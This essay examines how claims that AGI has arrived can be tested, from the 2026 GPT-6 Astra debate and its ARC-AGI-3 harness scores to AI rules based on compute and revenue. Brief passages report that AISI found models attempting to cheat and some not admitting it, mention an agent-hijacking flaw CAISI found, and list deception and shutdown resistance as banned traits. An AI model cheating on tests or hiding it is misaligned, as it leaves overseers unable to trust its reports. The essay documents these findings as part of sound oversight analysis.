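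Calibration also sets only the two ends of the scale. A thermometer maker can mark the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the space between them evenly because mercury expands at a nearly constant rate, but no comparable law links a test score of 50 percent to half of general intelligence. Proto-AGI lies somewhere in the middle, where scores are hardest to interpret.

The regress is much less of a problem for tests of whether a demonstration is honest. There are many examples of prepared demonstrations, and an examiner can build one on purpose, as the foundation did with its program that replays human moves. If the test fails to catch it, the examiner knows the test needs fixing.

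### What an official test would need

A government could run a useful test under these conditions:

- The examiners write the problems themselves, keep them secret and make them different in kind from any published examples. They retire a problem once it has passed through a developer's servers.
- Every system gets the same number of runs, which the examiners set in advance, and they publish all the results.
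- The examiners test each system with a standard harness and with the developer's own, and report both scores.
- The test runs on computers that the examiners control. They keep a full record of what each system does, and they decide beforehand how to count cheating.
- A representative sample of adults takes the same test, and so do several programs that are narrow by design.
- Some of the tasks come from the work that the government wants to fund or fears, including work that only a person can mark.
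- The developer has no say over publication. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of this, because OpenAI had to approve the report. METR did not change its conclusions, but it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A government has the means to do all of this. To produce 135 games, the ARC Prize Foundation tested 414 candidates and recorded about 428 hours of human play. Running a leading model through the full test can cost tens of thousands of dollars, and METR needs at least a week or two for one of its evaluations. The government would have to keep paying for new problems, since developers overtook ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 within a year of their release.

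Such a test would be a good check on whether a demonstration is honest, because a system that depends on prepared answers would fail it, and examiners who controlled the computers would rule out a hidden operator. It would measure generality only across the kinds of task the examiners included. It would be a weak guide to a project's potential. In March 2026 the best models from four leading developers scored 0.5 percent or less on ARC-AGI-3, and within six months one of those developers had a model that scored above 60 percent.

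## What happened when claims that AGI had arrived were checked in 2026?

GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that passed 60 percent on ARC-AGI-3, also prompted the year's most prominent claims that AGI had arrived. When OpenAI released it on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to the "AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. In February, four academics had made a similar claim about earlier models. Outsiders could examine these systems far more closely than anyone could examine the perceptron in 1958, but they still disagreed about whether the systems were AGI.

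### The case in *Nature* and the reply

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields range from philosophy to machine learning, argued in the journal *Nature* that the leading language models were already generally intelligent. They used a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They did not think there was an exact threshold for general intelligence, but they thought it was enough to judge by clear cases, such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't.

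In the University of California's account of the comment, Erika Johnson describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is basic literacy and ordinary conversation, the second is gold-medal results in academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues held that the models had reached the first two and that few people ever reach the third. In a 2025 experiment on conversation, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 percent of the time, more often than they picked the real people.

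The argument is persuasive mainly because it holds machines to the standard people apply to one another. An employer doesn't look inside an applicant's head to check that they understand, and a person with a few false memories still counts as intelligent. But Chen and colleagues did not keep to their definition. They answered the objection that language models have no body by saying that movement is separate from intelligence, and gave the physicist Stephen Hawking as an example. Daniel Story, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, pointed out that controlling movement is something human minds do, so a definition based on human tasks cannot simply leave it out.

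In the same discussion, Tim Maudlin objected to the definition itself. In principle, a table listing a good reply to every possible conversation could pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, because even for conversations only 100 characters long, with 30 possible characters, it would need about 10^148 entries, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Maudlin accepts this, but thinks the example still shows that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers. People know that other people think roughly as they do, so a good answer from a person is better evidence of intelligence than the same answer from a machine.

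In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus similarly pointed out that trained pigeons can pick out photographs that contain people, even among photographs they have never seen, but that this does not mean they can reason flexibly. They considered the original meaning of AGI to be robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including new ones, and accused Chen and colleagues of replacing it with success on benchmarks.

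The reply also described an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but the models gave confident ratings even when the evidence was thin, while people tended to withhold judgement. This is the reply's most useful example for a government, because it predicts a failure that an examiner could look for. Other parts of the reply soon looked less convincing. It called language models weak at long tasks and played down their mathematical results as recombinations of known techniques. In September OpenAI published a computer-checked proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, and by November METR was reporting that models had succeeded at tasks that take a person about a week.

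### What the executives meant

Huang made his claim in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, using a definition of AGI that Fridman supplied, according to Kahn (2026) in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* Fridman asked how soon an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang replied, adding that the company would not have to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero percent. The two answers are consistent only because Fridman's definition is so easy to meet. An AI would satisfy it by building a company that made a fortune from one popular app and collapsed a month later.

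When Huang said in September that AGI had arrived, he gave no definition. He wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were coming. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI that February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" (quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*). Huang's financial interest is a good reason to want evidence from someone else, though it doesn't make the claim false.

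Brockman was more careful, saying he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but leaving users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold. This forecast of public opinion is closer to Goertzel and Pitt's AGI Sputnik, which depends on what people come to believe, than to a definition of AGI.

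Accounts differ on whether Brockman defined AGI. The Next Web reports that he used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither he nor Huang specified a definition. OpenAI's charter defines AGI differently, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

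| Speaker | Definition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, February | Can do almost all cognitive tasks a human can | Already here |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues, in reply | Robust, flexible competence in many environments, including new ones | Not here |
| Huang, March | Can build a company worth $1 billion, even briefly | Already here |
| Huang, September | None | Arrived with Astra |
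| Brockman, September | None that he clearly stated | About now, perhaps with Astra |

### Two scores for one model

The strongest evidence for Astra came from ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation ran the test itself, on games it had not published. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7 percent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 percent with a harness adapted to OpenAI's software.

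The harnesses differ in what they retain between moves. Astra produces hidden reasoning before each move. The standard harness then discards that reasoning and keeps only any notes Astra wrote. The adapted harness preserves the reasoning, in a form the examiners cannot read, and condenses the record when it grows too long.

OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored only 7.8 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that Sol had to work out each game from scratch at every move, and that the harness deleted the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. On the published games, fixing both problems raised Sol's score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

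Users can choose how much a model reasons before it acts, and ARC Prize tested Astra at six settings.

| Amount of reasoning | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapted harness, the reasoning setting hardly mattered. Astra scored 96.7 percent even with reasoning switched off, which suggests that better handling of the game record helped, in addition to the stored reasoning. At the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96 percent of the levels.

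The case for counting 62.7 percent is that every developer's model is tested under the same conditions. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games using only its own visible notes. The widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent mixed the two harnesses, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. The fair comparison is 62.7 percent with 7.8 percent, which is still a large improvement in one generation.

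Counting the 99.9 percent figure can be defended because customers use the model this way and human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The adapted harness manages memory but does not supply strategies for particular games. Live Science describes the harness as inaccessible to rival developers, but The Next Web reports that it relies on documented features that any developer using OpenAI's models can switch on. Officials should therefore use the higher figure to judge what the product can do and the lower one to compare laboratories.

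OpenAI reported its own figures less consistently. The draft announcement it sent to reporters gave 98.6 percent, and the published version gave about 99.9. Both figures match ARC Prize's results, at the maximum and high settings, so OpenAI seems to have switched to the best of several real results. That difference is trivial, but the changes to the published hallucination rate are harder to excuse. The rate, which measures how often a model makes things up, went from 4.2 percent to 2 percent and back after the launch.

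ARC Prize declined to call Astra an AGI. ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most problems managers face.

### Less flattering tests

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, found no overall improvement. Astra scored 61 on its Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, the same as Sol and five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra's hallucination rate on a knowledge test fell from 92 to 51 percent, and its Elo rating on long office-style tasks rose by about 80 points. But its rating fell by about as much on a benchmark of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, which means that judges would prefer Sol's work on those tasks in about 61 of 100 comparisons.

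TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that one of OpenAI's own benchmarks of economic work was missing from the launch. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so results on such benchmarks are directly relevant to the claim that AGI had arrived, and they were the weakest part of the case for it.

Epoch AI gave a more favourable ranking, placing a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, at the top of its index with Claude Fable 5.2, although both had fallen short on Epoch's own office work. Its ranking doesn't contradict Artificial Analysis's, because the two organisations tested different versions on different tasks. Both organisations found that models with high scores on hard tests did not reliably do well at paid work.

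The AGI Society, which represents the research community that popularized the term AGI, compared Astra with tests researchers had proposed since 1950. These include Turing's imitation game, Wozniak's coffee test, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers cannot explain. Nils Nilsson's employment test requires a machine to do the jobs people are paid for. The society found no generally accepted test among them. It had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other abilities.

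The results it did find were very uneven, with Astra much stronger in mathematics than in office work. Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. OpenAI reports that Sol scored 65.7 percent on the same software test and took nearly twice as long per task. On AutomationBench, which consists of business jobs that involve several applications, Astra scored 41.4 percent.

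### Ten tasks and a bet

In his answer to Huang, Marcus referred to a list of tasks from a bet he had made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, divide the ten tasks by difficulty:

- Four are within reach of ordinary adults: following a new film and knowing when to laugh, answering questions about a new novel, writing accurate short biographies and obituaries, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
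- Two need an expert: writing persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in plain language.
- Four are at the limit of human ability: writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check.

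If AI can do eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage comes out ahead on average only if the chance of success is above about 91 percent (20,000/22,000). A panel of judges will decide. They can allow some tailoring to each task, using perhaps $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but not ten completely separate systems.

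Even a system that managed all six of the easier tasks would need two of the hardest to pass. Most people would manage about four of the ten, although people are the standard example of general intelligence. Forrester similarly complains that several of the tasks describe superintelligence. In the bet itself, Marcus and Brundage agreed only that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, not that fewer would be evidence against it. Marcus could fairly say that nobody had shown Astra passing this test, but he could not use the list to show that Astra was not an AGI.

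### Which system is on trial?

Within days of Huang's post, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. The solution looks like a candidate for the ninth task on the list, a discovery of Nobel calibre. But according to the AGI Society, a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model found the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. Anyone who cites the proof as evidence that Astra is an AGI is therefore crediting Astra with the combined abilities of two systems.

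The same problem arises with a single model. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the version for ordinary customers refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks, while OpenAI gives certain partners access to more of the model's abilities. An inspector who bought a subscription would therefore underestimate what the model can do.

A model's score can also depend on its harness, the software built around it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 to clearing every level when run with a harness built by Nvidia. If clearing the benchmark's games made a system an AGI, whether Claude Opus 5 qualified would depend on the harness.

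A useful verdict on an AGI claim has to specify the model's version, harness, settings and usage restrictions. Even then, an official who tests only what is on sale may miss the system that matters most, which in September 2026 was probably the unreleased model that produced the Navier–Stokes proof.

### No official referee

The United States government examined Astra before its release. Forlini reports that OpenAI submitted the model under a voluntary agreement between technology companies and the Trump administration, the details of which are not public. Brockman called the process a good partnership but declined to explain how it worked. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), the agreement expressly does not give the government a power of advance approval, and the European Commission can evaluate a model only once it is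 on the market. Neither arrangement determines whether a model is an AGI, and no regulator certifies AGI, so Huang and Brockman did not need an official's agreement to announce it.

Under a 2019 agreement, Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred commercial partner for models up to, but not including, AGI. Kahn recounts that OpenAI's nonprofit board was reportedly to decide when AGI had been reached. The board would have been judging its own organisation's model, with a large commercial interest in the answer. The clause had apparently been removed by the time of the Stratechery interview.

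Under its own safety rules, OpenAI classified Astra as its first model to reach the "critical" level in cybersecurity, which means it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI slowed the release to add safety testing and limited access to the most dangerous abilities, without needing to decide whether Astra was generally intelligent.

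### Words and facts

This disagreement did not require any of the historical tricks. Astra had no hidden operator, and outsiders chose the games, ran them and published both scores. Forlini thought OpenAI's launch video looked staged, but the case for Astra's ability did not depend on it. Astra's supporters had better evidence of honesty than the makers of any of the earlier machines.

Much of the argument was about what "AGI" means. Musser interviewed three experts for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived with the first large language models, which were barely articulate but could do things nobody had trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who runs a research institute on machine consciousness, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from less text than a person reads. Ben Goertzel, who had doubted in 2012 that anyone could write a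 rigorous test, had been using Astra. He found that it was faster than he was but did nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacked a creative spark. If AGI is defined as matching people, the first of these findings is closer to evidence for AGI than against it.

The sceptics' best points, however, are about what Astra can do, and a clearer definition of AGI would not settle them. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. That prediction is easy to test. Astra's rating on workplace tasks also fell, and it failed more than half of the AutomationBench jobs. The evidence of broad ability was still strong, but these results show gaps that matter to an employer or a ministry.

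Hardly anyone checked whether Astra's approach was promising. The economist Basil Halperin proposed one way to do so (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). If investors expected AI to speed up economic growth, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise by roughly one percentage point for each extra point of growth. Astra's release barely moved these rates. The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi had found that long-term Treasury yields fell on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point around major model releases, which Halperin interpreted as disappointment.

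Investors may be wrong, and a general system that cost too much to run might not raise growth. But investors lose money when they misjudge a technology, and they can bet on its effects without agreeing on what AGI is.

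## What do laws and regulators measure instead of general intelligence?

No regulator certifies AGI, but several already decide which AI models and companies have extra legal duties. Most rely on something easier to check than general intelligence, such as the computation used to train a model or the developer's revenue. Government institutes also test for specific dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. A few bills and contracts name general or superhuman intelligence, but their definitions have been hard to apply.

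### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models, which it defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. An official applying this definition to each new model would face the same problem as Goertzel and Pitt's legislator, so the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a numerical threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The guidelines still leave room for judgement, since a model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose however much computation its training took.

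The Act sets a second threshold at 10^25 operations of training compute. It presumes that a model above this threshold poses a "systemic risk", and the developer must test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their developers must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents.

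Anyone who knows a language model's size and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute, *C*:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of pieces of text. For each piece, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more operations per parameter to work out how to adjust the model. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion pieces of text. Its training compute was therefore about

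6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

This estimate puts Llama 3.1 above the European threshold and below the Californian one. An inspector can check it using figures for the hardware. Meta reported using about 31 million hours of chip time. Each chip can perform almost 10^15 operations a second and ran at roughly 40 percent of that speed. Multiplying these figures gives about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, 16 percent more than the first estimate. The Commission accepts either method and allows an error of up to 30 percent.

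A regulator can use these figures before the model exists, whereas it can test abilities only once there is a model to test. A developer chooses the size of the model and the amount of text before training starts, and the AI Act requires it to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Large training runs are also hard to hide. At the speed Meta achieved, 10^26 operations would occupy 10,000 of the same chips for more than nine months, so the chipmaker, the landlord and the electricity company would all have records. Electricity use is also easier to check than code, since an inspector who read OpenCog's code could not tell whether it belonged to an AGI project.

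Compute also has some value for forecasting AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, reviews methods of predicting AGI and finds most of them immature. It makes a partial exception for trends in compute, which follow from hardware economics and investors' bets.

### Three objections to counting compute

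Algorithms improve, so a fixed amount of compute produces a more capable model every year. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train at the start of 2026 would take only 10^25 by the spring of 2028. In December 2024 the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 already performed about as well as the leading models of the time, though its training took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the European threshold. That figure is based on the 37 billion parameters it used for each piece of text and the 14.8 trillion pieces it learned from.

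Governments have made this mistake with computers before. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's terms, describes how American export controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million operations a second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed. Officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade, and the controls still became less and less effective. The review calls this governance misspecification, in which a law's proxy for a danger gradually stops matching the danger.

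The usual reply is that officials can revise the threshold, as the Commission has the power to do. But California's legislature removed the state attorney general's power to adjust one of the definitions in SB 53 by regulation, according to a September analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Officials also have to decide what the threshold is for. If it marks a fixed level of danger, they should lower it as algorithms improve. If it is meant to cover only the few most advanced developers, they should raise it as computers get cheaper. The export controls had the second aim, so their threshold kept rising.

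A second objection is that a model's performance also depends on computation used after the main training run. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 12 points higher on ARC-AGI-1 when it used 172 times as much computation to answer. SB 53 counts later rounds of training toward its threshold, and the Commission's guidelines also count the computation used to generate artificial training data, but neither counts the computation used to run the finished model. Defenders of thresholds can reply that users must pay for this computation with every question, so few people can afford much of it. That reply is much less reassuring about governments and large companies than about ordinary criminals.

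Small models can also be dangerous. Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. The formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, well below both thresholds. Its developers still left out the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals and plants because of the risk. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous.

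A legislature can address this by setting several thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold, for instance after a warning from its panel of independent scientists, and a developer above the threshold can argue that its model is harmless. The threshold then serves as a simple first filter, and people correct its misses and false alarms. The final version of California's SB 53 provides no way to cover a model below its threshold.

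These objections are strong reasons not to treat compute as a measure of danger or generality, but none is a good reason to stop using compute thresholds to choose which developers to examine.

### Revenue and spending

A compute threshold can burden a university or a new company as heavily as it does Google. In July 2025, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added a second condition to SB 53, annual revenue of $100 million, to spare smaller start-ups. The legislature later raised the figure to $500 million to address opponents' objections. Under the final law, every developer above the compute threshold has some duties, but only those that also meet the revenue threshold must publish a full plan for managing catastrophic risks.

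The Frontier Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in Congress in July 2026, relies more heavily on company size. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* explains that the bill would base audit and assessment requirements on a developer's revenue and resources. A new under secretary of commerce would license independent organisations to carry out the assessments. The commerce secretary could suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk".

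Accountants already check revenue, and a company cannot lower it with a better algorithm. But a company may build a dangerous model long before it has much revenue, or without ever having much. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024 by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring without selling a product. A rule based only on revenue would have missed it. A revenue rule also always needs another condition, because a company with enormous revenue, such as a supermarket chain, may never train a model.

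Spending is closer to what the regulator cares about. SB 1047 would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average market prices. At $2 per chip-hour and Meta's training speed, 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. At $1 per chip-hour, the same run would cost $70 million and the law would not apply, even though the model would be just as capable. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan suggested using a company's total spending on AI research and development instead. That would reduce the incentive to split a project into several runs that each fall just below the threshold. It would also cover a company whose research methods or unreleased models are dangerous.

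### Tests for dangerous abilities

Governments use size and spending to decide whom to examine, but they have to test a model to find out what it can do. Britain's AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, both test models for specific abilities that could cause serious harm, chiefly in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons.

In hacking tests, examiners set up computers with known flaws and see whether a model can break in. They rate each task by the experience a person would need to complete it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 states that models completed about half of the apprentice-level tasks, up from just over a tenth in early 2024. In biology, examiners can compare people who have access to a model with people who don't. AISI reported that novices with access to an AI model were almost five times as likely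 to write a feasible laboratory plan for recovering a virus as novices who had only the internet. This difference, called uplift, measures how much danger the model adds to what people can already do.

These tests work without a definition of AGI because they check whether a model can cause a specific harm, such as breaking into a network. The result matters whether the model is a general assistant or a narrow hacking program, and a minister who thinks AGI is a meaningless phrase can still act on it. A test of general intelligence needs agreement on which abilities to include and how to combine them, whereas a single dangerous ability may be enough to justify a restriction. OpenAI used the same approach when it limited access to Astra because of the model's skill at hacking.

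Examiners find only the dangers they thought to look for. A more general system can do more things that nobody has thought to test, so generality still gives regulators a reason to keep extending the tests. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks also often stop distinguishing between models within two years. They want governments to fund continuous testing outside the companies, and name both institutes as places to do it.

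The institutes' main practical problem is access, because neither has the legal power to demand an unreleased model. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to give the American institute access to major models before and after release, and they have similar arrangements with AISI. Examiners also want versions without the usual safeguards, because a model that refuses to help with an attack may still be capable of carrying one out. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had supplied such versions, and that it had let AISI read the hidden reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. That year CAISI's staff found two previously unknown security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Before OpenAI fixed them, an attacker who combined them with another technique could take control of the agent's computer about half the time.

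If a developer publishes a model's parameters, governments can study the model without permission. In 2025, CAISI examined several DeepSeek models by downloading them and running them on its own computers. Governments can therefore often study a foreign open model more freely than a closed domestic one.

### The executive order of 2026

On 2 June 2026, US President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. He had withdrawn an earlier draft in May, partly because it gave the government longer to review each model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models*.

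The order measures only one kind of ability. Its testing process is classified and assesses advanced hacking, as Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* explains. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency must develop benchmarks to identify frontier models. A model that scores above a set threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", a decision the NSA director makes after consulting other security officials, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

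A developer may ask whether its model is covered. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. It can also work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a compulsory licence for new models.

Secrecy makes the test hard to train for, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible or whether the NSA applies it equally to every company. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also notes that major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the risks. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone design a virus would apparently fall outside the order.

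### Bills that name superintelligence

Some legislators want to ban a level of intelligence. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI wrote. Private members' bills like this one rarely become law, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* points out. The most detailed American attempt is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538.

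Sanders and Casar changed the definition in their proposed ban within three weeks. Their first published summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the ban to systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks". This is AGI as Schuett and colleagues define it, and it doesn't require superhuman performance. Systems that meet this definition were already on sale, according to the view Chen and colleagues defended in *Nature*. Sanders announced the plan on the day OpenAI released Astra, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) mentions.

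The 23 September version, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, is narrower. It bans AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Suppose a system beats the median adult at nine of ten abilities but beats the best specialists at only two. The first part of the ban would cover it if "human" means a typical person, but not if it means the best people in each field.

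The word "most" is also hard to apply. A system that is better than people at mathematics but worse at writing, planning, memory and social judgement exceeds them in one domain out of five. If the examiner instead divides mathematics into algebra, geometry, calculus, probability and logic, the same system exceeds people in five domains out of nine, which is most of them. Majumdar proved that this kind of verdict depends on the choice of tasks, and the published definition does not specify the tasks.

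Such vagueness matters more in criminal law than in a research paper. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reports that people who recklessly break certain provisions of the bill could go to prison for up to 20 years. American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. The proposed Department of Artificial Intelligence could supply the missing list of domains in a detailed rule, but then the department, rather than Congress, would be defining superintelligence.

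The second part of the definition raises a different problem, because nobody can safely test whether a system could disempower humanity. The bill partly deals with this by also banning "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans and modify the system's own functions. Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* adds resisting shutdown and substantially accelerating AI research. These characteristics are far easier to test, and government institutes already examine some of them, but they could be read very broadly. AISI found attempted cheating in every model it checked, and some of those models did not admit to it afterwards, so a strict inspector might decide that several products now on sale deceive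 humans to escape oversight.

The bill's temporary pause uses a compute threshold instead of the definition. Until the new department had staff and safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a system that used 10^25 or more training operations. The department's secretary would adjust that figure each year. By the estimate above, the pause would cover Llama 3.1, a 2024 model that nobody considers superintelligent. The rule is clear enough to enforce, but it applies to something quite different from what the bill's title describes.

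An earlier bill makes a similar distinction. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a programme at the Department of Energy to evaluate advanced AI. According to Congress Docket, a guide to legislation, the bill defines artificial superintelligence partly by long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance. But it defines an "advanced" system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, unless Congress approves a different definition proposed by the energy secretary.

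Courts cannot rely on ordinary language to settle what terms such as "superintelligence" mean. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that judges in many countries read a legal term by its ordinary meaning, which may differ from the meaning experts give it. In September Trump told the United Nations that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake (quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*). If that usage spread, a ban on superintelligence that didn't define the term might seem to cover ordinary software such as spellcheckers.

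The Sanders and Casar bill is still in committee. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

| Rule | What it measures | Who applies it | Status in December 2026 |
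|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations in training, with exceptions | European Commission | In force |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | Developers, under the state attorney general | In force |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability, by a classified test | Director of the NSA | Signed, but voluntary for developers |
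| Frontier Act | The company's revenue and resources | Commerce Department and licensed assessors | Proposed |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10^26 operations | Department of Energy | Proposed |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | At least 10^25 operations for the pause, superhuman performance for the ban | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Proposed |

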